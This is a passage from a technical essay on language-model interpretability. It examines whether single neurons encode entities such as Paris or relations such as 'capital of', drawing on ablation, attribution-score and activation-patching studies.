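This is an inference from the map, but the map has more evidence for it. Some closely related entities have names that end differently, such as New York and New York City, *Alien* and *Aliens*, or Jesus and Jesus in Islam. None of these pairs share a cell. Only four pairs in the map end in the same word, and three of them share a cell. The fourth is Mexico, with neuron 977 in layer 1, and New Mexico, with neuron 10866 in layer 4. The later layer fits the idea that the model needs some depth to combine "New" with "Mexico", though a single pair can't show that. In this small sample, the last word of a name predicts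 sharing better than relatedness does.

Tests with other forms of a name, however, suggest that these neurons do not just detect one string of letters. Yona and colleagues found the same top neuron for "FBI" and for the agency's full name, which have no word in common, and the top neuron for "Paris" was also the top one for the city's name in other scripts. The test with variants of "Barack Obama", most of which kept the same top neuron, is weaker evidence because a misspelled first name still leaves "Obama" at the end.

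Both explanations may be partly right. A neuron could detect Madrid under many spellings and also fire when the word appears at the end of a football club's name. Helen of Troy would still have no neuron of her own, which is odd if the neurons represent identities, since she is a person and Troy is a city. Her entry in the map also failed the ablation test. The evidence on name variants comes from only three very famous entities, and in the four non-Qwen families, the top neuron stayed the same across variants only 30% to 50% of the time. One could test the two explanations by recording the Madrid neuron on "Miguel de la Madrid", a former president of Mexico who shares only a word with the city.

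Madrid and Atlético de Madrid also pass the ablation test, so suppressing neuron 10473 in layer 2 impairs what the model can recall about both the city and the club. A neuron can pass without being specific to one entity, because the test doesn't compare the target with every entity that might depend on the same neuron.

### Neighbours as controls

The Aniston cell seemed to represent one person until researchers saw that it also responded to Kudrow. Similarly, a Paris cell has to be tested on text about Madrid, and the published controls do this only in part.

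Trump is a reasonable comparison for Obama, since both are American presidents and texts often mention them together. His score barely moved when the Obama neuron was set to −3, which is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on that neuron for presidents in general. The closest thing to a test of two capitals was in Qwen3-8B, where Yona and colleagues suppressed the London neuron and used Paris as the control. Recall about London dropped more than recall about Paris, though the separation was less clean than for Obama and Trump in Qwen2.5-7B. They reported this pair because Obama and Trump had given noisier results in Qwen3-8B, so it may make that model's neurons look somewhat more selective than they are.

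The injection experiment used a cell from a different entity as its control, but Yona and colleagues don't identify the entities. If they drew them at random from the 200, most were unrelated to the target. We would expect a cell for *Toy Story* or Nebraska to fail to produce the name of Obama's wife. A cell for a related entity could do much better on some questions. Injecting the Madrid cell into "What continent is X on?" should give Europe, which is also right for Paris. The 1.8% for wrong cells is therefore evidence that an arbitrary cell won't work, but not that the model distinguishes related cities.

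The map can't show that the Paris neuron is inactive on Madrid prompts. It would look the same if that neuron (layer 1, neuron 231) had a z of 10 on Paris prompts and 8 on Madrid prompts, while Madrid's own neuron had a z of 12 on Madrid prompts, with all three responses equally steady. To settle this, one could record the top neuron for each of the 11 capitals on prompts about all 11, which gives 121 values, and check whether each neuron responds mainly to its own city. A causal test would be to suppress the Paris neuron and ask the model about Madrid.

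### When a network should have single-concept neurons

There is also a theoretical reason why training could produce a neuron for one thing. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies a network that learns to classify inputs generated by a few hidden variables, which one can think of as concepts, each present to some degree. The best solution has each neuron track exactly one variable if the network has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. The proof also assumes that the variables are independent within each class and often close to zero.

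A small calculation shows why the ban on negative activations matters. Let x and y be independent, nonnegative concepts, each with mean 1 and variance 1. Let the penalty on a neuron be its average squared activation, which equals its squared mean plus its variance. The table compares a network with one neuron per concept to a network whose neurons mix the two concepts.

| Neuron | Mean | Variance | Cost |
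|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (x + y)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | 3 |
| (x − y)/√2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two separate neurons have a total penalty of 4, and so do the two mixed ones, so training favors neither arrangement if activations can have either sign. But (x − y)/√2 is negative whenever y is larger than x, so a neuron can't represent it if activations can't be negative. The network would then have to combine (x + y)/√2 with something like y, for a total penalty of 5, so separate neurons would have the lowest penalty.

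In simulations with ten random starts, Zhou and Klindt's networks learned one variable per neuron only when the variables were sparse and the activations were non-negative. In the other set-ups, the neurons held mixtures of variables, but a linear combination of neurons could still recover each variable.

They offer this as a possible explanation of grandmother cells. The explanation doesn't carry over easily to Qwen2.5-7B, because gated neurons can have positive or negative activations. The model also has fewer neurons than things to represent. Zhou and Klindt prove that when there are too few neurons, the best encoding is generally not even a linear mixture of the variables. In a test with eight variables, a non-linear encoder beat a linear one with two, four or six neurons, but had no advantage with eight. The theorem shows that a neuron for Paris is possible in principle, but the case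 that Qwen has one still depends on the experiments.

### Small circuits without a neuron for each city

A model might need only a few neurons for any one task, whether or not each city has its own neuron. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task. Interpretability researchers had generally assumed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful, so they had turned to the learned features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Arora and colleagues challenged this assumption in January 2026 with the verb-agreement experiments in Llama 3.1 8B.

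For each of four sentence types, they built each circuit from 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. They checked that the circuit alone preserved the model's preference for the right verb form, and that the preference vanished when they set only the circuit's activations to their averages. With the better method of estimating contributions, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both checks. SAE features did no better at the same circuit size, and results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

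Besides grammatical agreement, Arora and colleagues used 50 questions about geography, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. To answer, the model, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, 257 neurons each contributed more than 0.5% of the output score. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". When they suppressed the two neurons in the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

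Llama seems to use the two neurons in the Dallas group for other Texan cities too. An automatic labelling system described one as responding primarily to Houston and the other to various locations in Texas. These labels are rough, though. The same system described a neuron in the verb-agreement circuit as responding to words for qualities or categories, but Arora and colleagues read the texts that activate it most and concluded that it responds to plural nouns in several languages.

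In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, Dallas and Houston have separate entity cells, and both passed the ablation test. The two results may not conflict, since Yona and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and only five of its cells passed both tests. The question also matters, because the model needs only the state to get to Austin, and any Texan city would give the same answer. A neuron for Texan cities in general may therefore be mostly responsible for the answer, and a Dallas cell could exist but fall below the 0.5% threshold. A question whose answer differs between Dallas and Houston would be a better test for such a cell.

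Neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the clearest effect of any single neuron in this study, responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, not to any particular city. By rescaling only this neuron, Arora and colleagues switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") in most of the 50 questions.

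## The view that relations are stored apart from entities

A neuron like 8079, which responds to a kind of statement and not to a particular city, would be active for both Paris and Madrid if the same question were asked about each. Its activity would not show how the model represents either city. Besides common properties and crowding, then, another possible reason for shared neurons is that some respond to the relation, which the model may store separately from information about the city.

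### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 statements for each of two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, and kept only those the model completed correctly. For example, "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple".

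Each attention head computes weights that determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. Geva and colleagues set some of these weights to zero to stop information from passing between two positions in a given range of layers. When they blocked attention from the last token to the entity's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and information about the entity later.

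They also examined the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. At each layer they converted it into scores for words, as the model does after the final layer, and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring words occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Most of these related words came from early MLPs. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

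The last step is to pick out the attribute that matches the relation. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention block added a vector to the last token that pointed to the final answer more than to any other word. That figure fell to 30.2% when the last token had no access to the entity's tokens, and to 31.5% when it had no access to the relation's. At the entity's token, the answer usually ranked far from the top among candidate words, at about 1,000 on average, so the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent attribute.

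On this account, when a model processes "Paris is in the country of", the vector at "Paris" comes to hold France, French and Europe. The vector at "of" comes to hold the relation, which attention heads in the upper layers use to read France from the vector at "Paris". If the prompt began with "Madrid" instead, the vector at the city's token would differ, but the vector at "of" would be nearly the same until the attention heads added the country to it.

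The division between positions isn't complete, though. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention in some layers can't stop information that moved in earlier ones. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that in prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", some information about the player had already reached the earlier relation tokens by the time the last token read them. *Relation Also Knows* (2025) argues that accounts of recall centred on the entity neglect the relation, and that this is why edits to a model can change more than they should.

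### Neurons that respond to a relation

Geva and colleagues followed information between tokens and layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead looked for neurons that respond to particular relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They used 12 relations with more than 300 known facts each, such as company_ceo, landmark_country and star_constellation (the constellation a star belongs to). For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and turned the rest into prompts like "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".

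The positive examples were the prompts that the model answered correctly, and four times as many negatives came from the other relations. Liu and colleagues averaged each unit's output over all the tokens of a prompt and scored the unit by its average precision. They sorted the prompts by the unit's output, highest first, and at each positive prompt calculated the share of prompts so far that were positive. The score is the average of these shares. If there were three positives, ranked first, second and fourth, the shares would be 1, 1 and 3/4, and the score 0.92. A unit that responds only to the right relation scores 1, while one that ignores the relation scores about 0.2, because a fifth of the prompts are positive. They took the 3,000 units with the highest scores as the relation's neurons.

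Liu and colleagues counted every output of the three weight matrices in the MLP as a unit, so these units differ slightly from the neurons discussed so far. Each gated neuron appears twice, once for its gate and once for the value the gate multiplies, and the pool also includes the coordinates of the MLP's output. The 3,000 units are about 0.4% of the 835,584 in the 7B model.

Liu and colleagues tested the units by setting the units' outputs to zero and asking the model the 50 held-out questions, which shared no entities with the search prompts. Accuracy dropped clearly for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random units made little difference. The search can't simply have found units for individual companies such as NVIDIA, since the test questions were about different ones.

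The size of the effect varied a lot between relations. In the 7B model, switching off only 50 units reduced accuracy on star_constellation from 80% to 50%. The same model still answered about 20% of the person_occupation questions correctly with 50,000 units off. With 3,000 off, accuracy reached zero for only one relation, landmark_country in the 13B model.

Many facts also had more than one group of units supporting them. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 held-out prompts correctly with the top 1,000 units off but not with the top 3,000 off. When only the additional 2,000 were off, 25 of these answers failed. The other 78 failed only when both groups were off. Similarly, Shilov and colleagues could remove the vowel behaviour only by switching off all six neurons. Facts that the models still recalled with all 3,000 units off tended to appear more often in Dolma, a large open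 collection of text, though this was statistically significant only in the 13B model (p = 0.03, against 0.11 in the 7B model). Facts about Paris and Madrid are very common, so they may depend less on such units than the average fact in the study.

Average accuracy on the other relations stayed roughly stable until 3,000 to 10,000 units were off. But averages hide large effects between particular pairs.

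| Units switched off | Relation tested | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| person_pro_sport | person_sport_position | Large drop in both models, but not in the reverse direction |
| star_constellation | landmark_continent | Clear drop in both models |
| landmark_country | landmark_continent | Gain in 7B, drop in 13B |
| company_ceo | company_hq | Small gain in both models |

The first row makes sense if the model has to determine the sport before the position. Liu and colleagues suggest that stars and continents both involve location. They interpret the gains as interference, where units for one relation can disrupt another. They find more of this interference in the smaller model.

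Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on the earlier study, report in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* that the connections between relations are not a side effect of shared entities, but that the results depend on which internal signal the search uses. Liu and colleagues had already found a case of this in the earlier study. When they took all 3,000 units from the values that the gates multiply, switching them off had little effect on most relations, while switching off units taken only from the gates had almost as much effect as switching off the full mixture. Setting either factor to zero silences a gated neuron completely, so the difference must come from which neurons each ranking selects.

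### Relation neurons and concept neurons

Some relations had many of their 3,000 units in common. The relations person_mother and person_father, which cover many of the same people, shared 2,053 units. But person_occupation and person_sport_position shared 297 units, compared with about 11 expected by chance, even though they had almost no people in common.

Liu and colleagues point out that a relation connects two kinds of things, as company_ceo connects companies to people. They therefore used the same search to find units for 11 kinds of things, which they call concepts, such as companies, landmarks and stars. The prompts for concepts had the form "Lincoln has a", which specifies no relation, so a unit that distinguishes these prompts should be responding to the kind of entity.

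Most units belonged to a relation or to a concept, but not to both. The clear exceptions in the 13B model were company_ceo with companies, company_hq with cities, and landmark_continent with landmarks. Units for company names are active in every company_ceo prompt, so averaging over tokens includes their activity at "NVIDIA" even if they do nothing at the end of the question. The answer can also cause overlap, since a question about a company's headquarters calls for a city and so activates units that help the model produce city names. This would explain why relations about the same kind of entity, or with the same kind of answer, share units.

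The concepts in this comparison are kinds, such as "company", rather than individual entities. A neuron that responds to every city would count as a concept neuron and would be active for both Paris and Madrid. Liu and colleagues did not compare their relation units with neurons for individual entities, such as the candidate cells that Yona and colleagues found. Their results therefore support a partial separation between "is the CEO of" and "company", but do not establish one between "is in the country of" and Paris.

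### Moving a relation into another prompt

A more direct way to separate relation information from entity information is to move the relation from one prompt to another. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) first looked for the layers where this might work. They disrupted the entity or relation tokens with noise, restored one internal state at a time to its original value, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, restoring the last token's state recovered neither kind of information in layers 0 to 3, only the relation in layers 4 to 15, and both from layer 16 on.

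The researchers then copied the last token's states from one prompt into another, from the first layer up to a layer they varied. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second for the language of Japan. If the copied states carry only the relation, the model should answer "Tokyo", which neither prompt asked for. If they also carry the entity, it should answer "Paris".

For countries and capitals, when the copied range ended between layers 9 and 17, the model gave the answer corresponding to "Tokyo" 88.3% of the time and the one corresponding to "Paris" 3.5% of the time. When it ended at layer 18 or later, the figures were 3.3% for "Tokyo" and 94.1% for "Paris". All ten relations tested showed the same pattern, with 82% to 91% success in the middle range.

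The states worked even when the prompt contained no relation. Wang and colleagues gave the model only the word "Given", an entity and a comma, and inserted the states at the last token. For most relations, accuracy was close to that with a full question, but not for harder ones such as a company's chief executive.

These results show that for several layers the last token's state carries a usable relation with little trace of the particular entity. The model could still read the entity from its own token in the prompt that received the state. We can't tell from this experiment whether the state also contains the kind of entity, because for every country–capital pair the donor and recipient prompts were both about a country. A state that meant "the capital of this country" would have worked as well as one that meant "the capital of this".

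### The relation takes effect before the entity

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured the order in more detail in four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from eight families, including capitals, official languages, past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols. Only the capital and official-language prompts concern geography, and their entities are countries, so Paris appears as an answer.

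Agarwal copied the last token's state at one layer from a donor prompt into another prompt and checked whether the answer changed. For the relation test, the donor was "The official language of France is", the other prompt was "The capital of France is", and "French" counted as a success. For the entity test, the donor was "The capital of Japan is" and "Tokyo" counted as a success. The table gives the first layer at which the success rate exceeded 40% and stayed above 40% at the next layer tested.

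| Model | Layers in the model | Relation | Entity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap varied. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was 12 layers at 40% and 4 at 50%.

In the relation test, the donor state could have carried the word "French" rather than the relation. Agarwal checked this with a donor about the official language of Japan. At the best layer in each model, the answer was "French" or its equivalent in 79% to 86% of cases and "Japanese", the donor's answer, in at most 11%. So the state in these middle layers makes the model apply the donor's relation to the entity in its own prompt.

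Despite this delay, the model has information about the entity from the start, but that information controls the answer only once it reaches the last token. Agarwal compared replacing the last token's state with replacing the state at the entity's own token, using prompts with the same relation. In early and middle layers, replacing the state at the entity's token changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while replacing the last token's state changed it only about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, the pattern reversed. This order agrees with the one that Geva and colleagues inferred from blocking attention.

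### Relational signals in attention heads

If the last token receives the relation through attention, it should be possible to read the relation from the outputs of the heads that deliver it. Popovič and Färber tested this in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (April 2026), using three Llama models and one Qwen model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence with both entities blanked out and had it write the full sentence. Just before the model produced the second entity, they recorded what each head added to the residual stream, and they trained a linear probe to identify the relation from these outputs.

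With five possible relations and five training examples of each, probes on the separate contributions of the attention heads were right 90% to 91% of the time and probes on the full attention output 75% to 87%, against 20% for guessing. When Popovič and Färber kept only the part of each head's contribution that came from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the text, as expected if the model carries relation and entity information separately.

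An accuracy of 65% is still far above chance. One possible reason is that the entity itself often suggests the relation, since a bridge probably crosses something and a star probably belongs to a constellation. Alternatively, the relation may already have influenced which parts of the entity's information the heads picked up.

In a harder test with 16 relations, the probes' performance varied greatly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" but 40% for "part of". Probes did worse on relations with many possible answers and on relations between entities that are related in several ways. Paris, for example, is both in France and its capital. Popovič and Färber suggest that the model might represent such relations in overlapping directions, though they can't rule out other explanations. They also stress that their method explains the decisions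 of the probe, which may use information that the model ignores.

An ablation of attention heads found much less separation. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a study of how distracting context affects a model's answers, switched off a circuit identified for country–capital prompts and tested the model on other relations without any distracting text. The right constellation for a star was among the model's top three answers 85.6% of the time before the circuit was switched off and 41.7% afterward. The same measure for a landmark's country, a relation much closer in meaning to country–capital, barely changed, from 90.0% to 88.0%. Part of the circuit evidently matters for other relations too, and closeness in meaning to country–capital didn't predict which ones.

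### Position, layer and neuron

Most of this evidence concerns where information is in the prompt and when it takes effect. That doesn't determine which neurons the model uses, because an MLP applies the same neurons at every token position. For example, a neuron in layer 14 could fire at "Paris" because Paris is a capital and at "of" because the prompt asks for a country. Switching that neuron off everywhere would damage the processing of both the entity and the relation, even though they are at different positions.

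Layers are more informative, since each MLP neuron belongs to only one layer. If all entity neurons were in early layers and all relation neurons in middle layers, the two sets could not overlap. In partial support of this, Yona and colleagues found almost all their candidate entity cells in the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and Liu and colleagues found most relation units in the middle layers of Llama-2. But the two studies used different models and looked at different tokens. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) also finds the strongest evidence of relations in middle layers, but reports that this evidence is not confined to a single layer.

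Agarwal's gap between layers doesn't supply the missing evidence. It shows the layer at which each kind of information begins to control the last token, but the entity is present at its own token throughout. In layer 14 of Llama-3-8B, for example, the relation is active at the end of the prompt while the entity is active earlier in it, and the same neurons process both. Agarwal and Wang and colleagues also replaced entire state vectors, which mix the contributions of many neurons, so their successful replacements don't show that any particular neuron belongs to the relation.

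Only the search by Liu and colleagues reaches the level of neurons, and it has trouble distinguishing a relation from the kind of entity that the relation applies to. Suppose a unit fires equally for every prompt about a company and for no others. Among the 12 relations, company_ceo and company_hq are about companies. If the negative examples came equally from the 11 other relations, the unit's score for company_ceo would be

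1 / (1 + 4/11) ≈ 0.73

although it doesn't distinguish a chief executive from a headquarters. The result depends on how many of the other relations are about the same kind of entity.

| Relation | Other relations about the same kind of entity | Score of a unit that detects only that kind |
|---|---|---|
| star_constellation | 0 | 1.00 |
| company_ceo | 1 | 0.73 |
| person_father | 5 | 0.35 |

A unit for stars would get a perfect score as a unit for constellations. This may partly explain why just 50 units had a large effect on that relation, but person_plays_instrument was about as sensitive, and a unit for people would score badly there. Liu and colleagues saw little overlap between the concept "person" and relations such as person_mother in the 13B model, and they suggest that "person" is too general a concept. Given the calculation, another possible reason is that the negative examples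 also contained many people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap was more widespread in the 7B model.

None of the 12 relations has a country or city as its entity. If "Paris is the capital of" were added to the list, a neuron that fires for any city would get a perfect score and be mistaken for a relation neuron. It would be active for both Paris and Madrid because both are cities, which is the first cause of sharing, rather than because of the question. Testing on cities left out of the search wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the neuron would fire for them too. Translating the prompts wouldn't reveal it either. Liu and colleagues did this and found that the units identified in English affected nearly all of the five other languages. That rules out a response to particular English words, but not to a kind of entity, because the prompts are about the same kinds of things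 in every language.

Hirlimann and colleagues found no strong set of units for product_company, the relation between a product and the company that makes it. They attribute this to the mixture of different things in the category. Switching off the units for car makers alone had a much stronger effect. Those units might represent the relation between a car and its maker, or they might respond to cars.

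The best evidence that some of these units represent relations comes from pairs of relations about the same kind of entity. If the units for company_ceo mainly detected companies, switching them off should have made it harder for the model to say where a company has its headquarters. Instead, accuracy on that question rose slightly in both models. The star_constellation relation had no second relation about stars to compare with, and "capital of" would have the same problem unless the list also included other questions about the same cities.

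## Whether attribution scores show what a shared neuron encodes

Liu and colleagues could look for relation neurons only because they compared prompts about different relations. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), the best-known search for the neurons behind a fact, makes no such comparison. It gives every MLP neuron an attribution score and calls the top scorers the fact's "knowledge neurons". Much of the later work on facts and neurons either uses this method or disputes it. However, a neuron can score highly for both Paris and Madrid without encoding either city.

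### The search on "The capital of France is"

In this prompt, France is the entity, "capital of" is the relation, and Paris is the attribute the model must supply. Dai and colleagues used BERT, an early Google model that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They examined the neurons at the blank, where "Paris" should go, so their search excluded any neuron that responds only at the word "France".

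Let w be a neuron's activation on this prompt, and let P(v) be the probability of "Paris" when one sets that activation to v. The score is

Attr = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the slope of P, and α runs from 0 (the neuron is off) to 1 (its normal activation). In practice Dai and colleagues added up 20 steps instead of computing the integral. Unlike the single slope that Shilov and colleagues use, the integral follows any bend in the effect, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus the score comes out as

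Attr = P(w) − P(0)

This is how much less likely "Paris" becomes when one switches the neuron off.

Dai and colleagues then filtered the neurons twice. For each prompt, they kept those that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They repeated this for paraphrases such as "France's capital is" and kept the neurons that passed for more than 70% of them. With nine paraphrases, a neuron has to pass for at least seven. They reasoned that paraphrases share the fact but not the wording, so neurons that respond to the wording should drop out.

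They ran the search on 27,738 facts from 34 relations and found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. For each relation, they moved the 70% cut up or down until the average fell between two and five, so the average can't show that BERT needs only about four neurons for a fact.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" claims that these neurons express the fact and hypothesizes that the MLPs store it. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neither change had much effect when the neurons were chosen by activation alone. The drop is less impressive than it looks, because a high attribution score already means that switching the neuron off lowers the probability. Doubling is a more independent test, since the score covers only activations between zero and the normal value.

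Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on web texts. They blanked out the answer in texts that mentioned both the entity and the answer, and a random word in texts that mentioned only the entity. The average activation was 0.485 in the first group and 0.019 in the second. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the strongest responses came from sentences that state it, while a sentence that only called Dublin a famed Irish city produced almost no response. So the two names alone are not enough to activate these neurons. But a neuron that turns on whenever the blank calls for any country's capital would have given the same results.

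### How a shared neuron gets a high score

A model turns its scores for words into probabilities by giving each word a weight and dividing that weight by the total. Suppose "Paris" and "Madrid" each start with a weight of 1, and all other words together have a weight of 4. Neuron C multiplies the weight of every capital by 4. Neuron F doubles the weight of "Paris" and does nothing else.

| State | Weight of "Paris" | Weight of "Madrid" | All other words | Probability of "Paris" |
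|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons on | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| C off | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.29 |
| F off | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |

C has a higher attribution score than F for the fact about Paris (0.21 against 0.17), but only F encodes which capital is the right one. With C off, "Paris" is still twice as likely as "Madrid", while with F off the two are equally likely. C would also score 0.21 on "The capital of Spain is", where another neuron favours "Madrid". The paraphrase filter can't remove C, because every paraphrase asks for a capital.

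In a shared code, a neuron that is off can also be as informative as one that is on, but its attribution score is always 0. In the two-neuron code for country and continent used earlier, Paris was the state (2, 0). The second neuron's activation is 0, so its score on any Paris prompt is 0, whatever the slope. Yet setting that neuron to 4 would change the state to the one for Japan.

Testing other prompts would reveal both problems. The next table shows the expected scores for neurons with different roles, where "high" means a high score for that prompt's right answer.

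| What the neuron responds to | The capital of France is | The capital of Spain is | The language of France is | The Louvre is in the city of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This one fact | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The answer "Paris" | High | Low | Low | High |
| France | High | Low | High | Possibly high |
| The capital relation | High | High | Low | Low |
| Any question about a city | High | High | Low | High |
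| The wording "The … of … is" | High | High | High | Low |

All six neurons look the same in the first column. Paraphrasing the first prompt removes only the neuron in the last row. The Spanish prompt separates the neurons in the first three rows from the others, and the remaining two prompts distinguish most of the rest.

Dai and colleagues counted the neurons that pairs of facts have in common. Out of about four neurons per fact, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. For neurons chosen by activation alone, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92, so the attribution scores remove many neurons that are active regardless of the fact. The remaining overlap is harder to interpret. Two facts about which continent an Asian country is in share both a relation and an answer, so their common neurons could encode either. The 0.09 average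 is also weak evidence about neurons for France, because few pairs of facts with different relations are about the same entity.

In their editing experiments, Dai and colleagues treated shared neurons differently from those specific to one fact. To change a single fact, they left out any neuron that also turned up for 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. The new answer then became the model's top choice 34.4% of the time. To erase a whole relation, they erased the 20 neurons that turned up most often for its facts. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, by 37% to 141% on the four relations they tried, and by 1% to 10% on other relations. Some of the neurons that the method assigns to single facts evidently matter to the relation as a whole, or to its usual kind of answer.

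### The same search on grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran almost the same search in BERT on a grammatical rule instead of a fact about the world. Singular nouns take "this" or "that", and plural nouns take "these" or "those", as in "those horses". They put each of 283 such word pairs into 1,000 sentences and looked for the neurons responsible for each pair.

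Neuron 1094 in layer 9 appeared for every pair with "these" or "those". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither appeared for pairs of the opposite number. From "those horses" alone, one could have taken neuron 1094 for a neuron about horses. One needs the other pairs to see that it concerns the plural, just as one would need Madrid to see that a supposed Paris neuron concerns capitals.

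When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, other plural words that had not been used to find it, such as "both" and "several", also became less likely. So did "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often precedes a plural one. They take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. They argue that the MLPs hold patterns of this kind instead of knowledge.

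Niu and colleagues also argue that the neurons seldom decide the outcome. Switching them off made the model choose the wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. A high score shows that a neuron shifts the probability of an answer, often without changing which answer is most likely. I don't think this proves that the neurons hold no knowledge. The same weak effects would appear if a fact were spread over many neurons, or if other neurons compensated, as Shilov and colleagues found with the neurons for "an".

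Niu and colleagues also show that changing a model's answer to a question may not change its answer to the reverse question. They used ROME, a method that rewrites part of an MLP's weights, to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy and "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. Similarly, neurons that score highly for "The capital of France is" may not matter for prompts about Paris.

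### Translations and paraphrases

Translating the prompts is another way to find out what a neuron responds to. *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* notes that completing "The capital of France is" requires knowledge of the concepts France and Paris, the relation between them, and the structure of the prompt, including its language. The study applied the method of Dai and colleagues to prompts in ten languages and to artificial prompts that belong to no natural language. Some knowledge neurons appeared in all ten languages, which the study takes to mean that the models retrieve facts partly independently of language.

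As with the relation units of Liu and colleagues, translation rules out a response to English wording, the last row of the table above, but not the other rows. A neuron that promotes "Paris" would pass this test in every language that spells the name the same way. The study also found that some of these neurons are for entities and others have several roles, so a high score alone does not establish a neuron's role.

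Even rewording a question in the same language often changes which neurons are found. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched separately for the neurons behind each paraphrase of a fact in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They computed a consistency score, the number of neurons found for more than one paraphrase divided by the number found for at least one. If the search finds neurons {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g} for three paraphrases, only a appears more than once among the seven neurons, so the score is 1/7, or 0.14.

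In Llama-3-8B, 77% of the facts fell below the consistency threshold with all three search methods, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. The facts above the threshold were not very consistent either. With the method of Dai and colleagues, their average score in Llama-3-8B was only 0.16, close to that of the invented example.

Some of this could be noise, since a neuron just above the cutoff for one wording may be just below it for another. Chen and colleagues tested this by erasing the neurons from the model. The table shows the results for the inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better, except in the last column.

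| Neurons erased | Fact erased for the original wording | Fact erased for other wordings | Unrelated facts kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording hardly damaged performance on the others, which suggests that the sets differ by more than noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tied more to the question than to the fact. They also found that weakening the strongest attention scores reduced the activation of a question's own neurons and barely affected other neurons, so they think attention selects which neurons take part.

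For the last row, Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by their mean attribution score across paraphrases minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This resembles the stability score of Yona and colleagues, who varied the attribute rather than only the wording. Neurons with steady scores are clearly better targets for editing. But a neuron for capitals would be perfectly steady across paraphrases of "The capital of France is", and a test on unrelated facts wouldn't reveal whether editing it had damaged what the model knows about Madrid.

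### Neurons that route instead of storing

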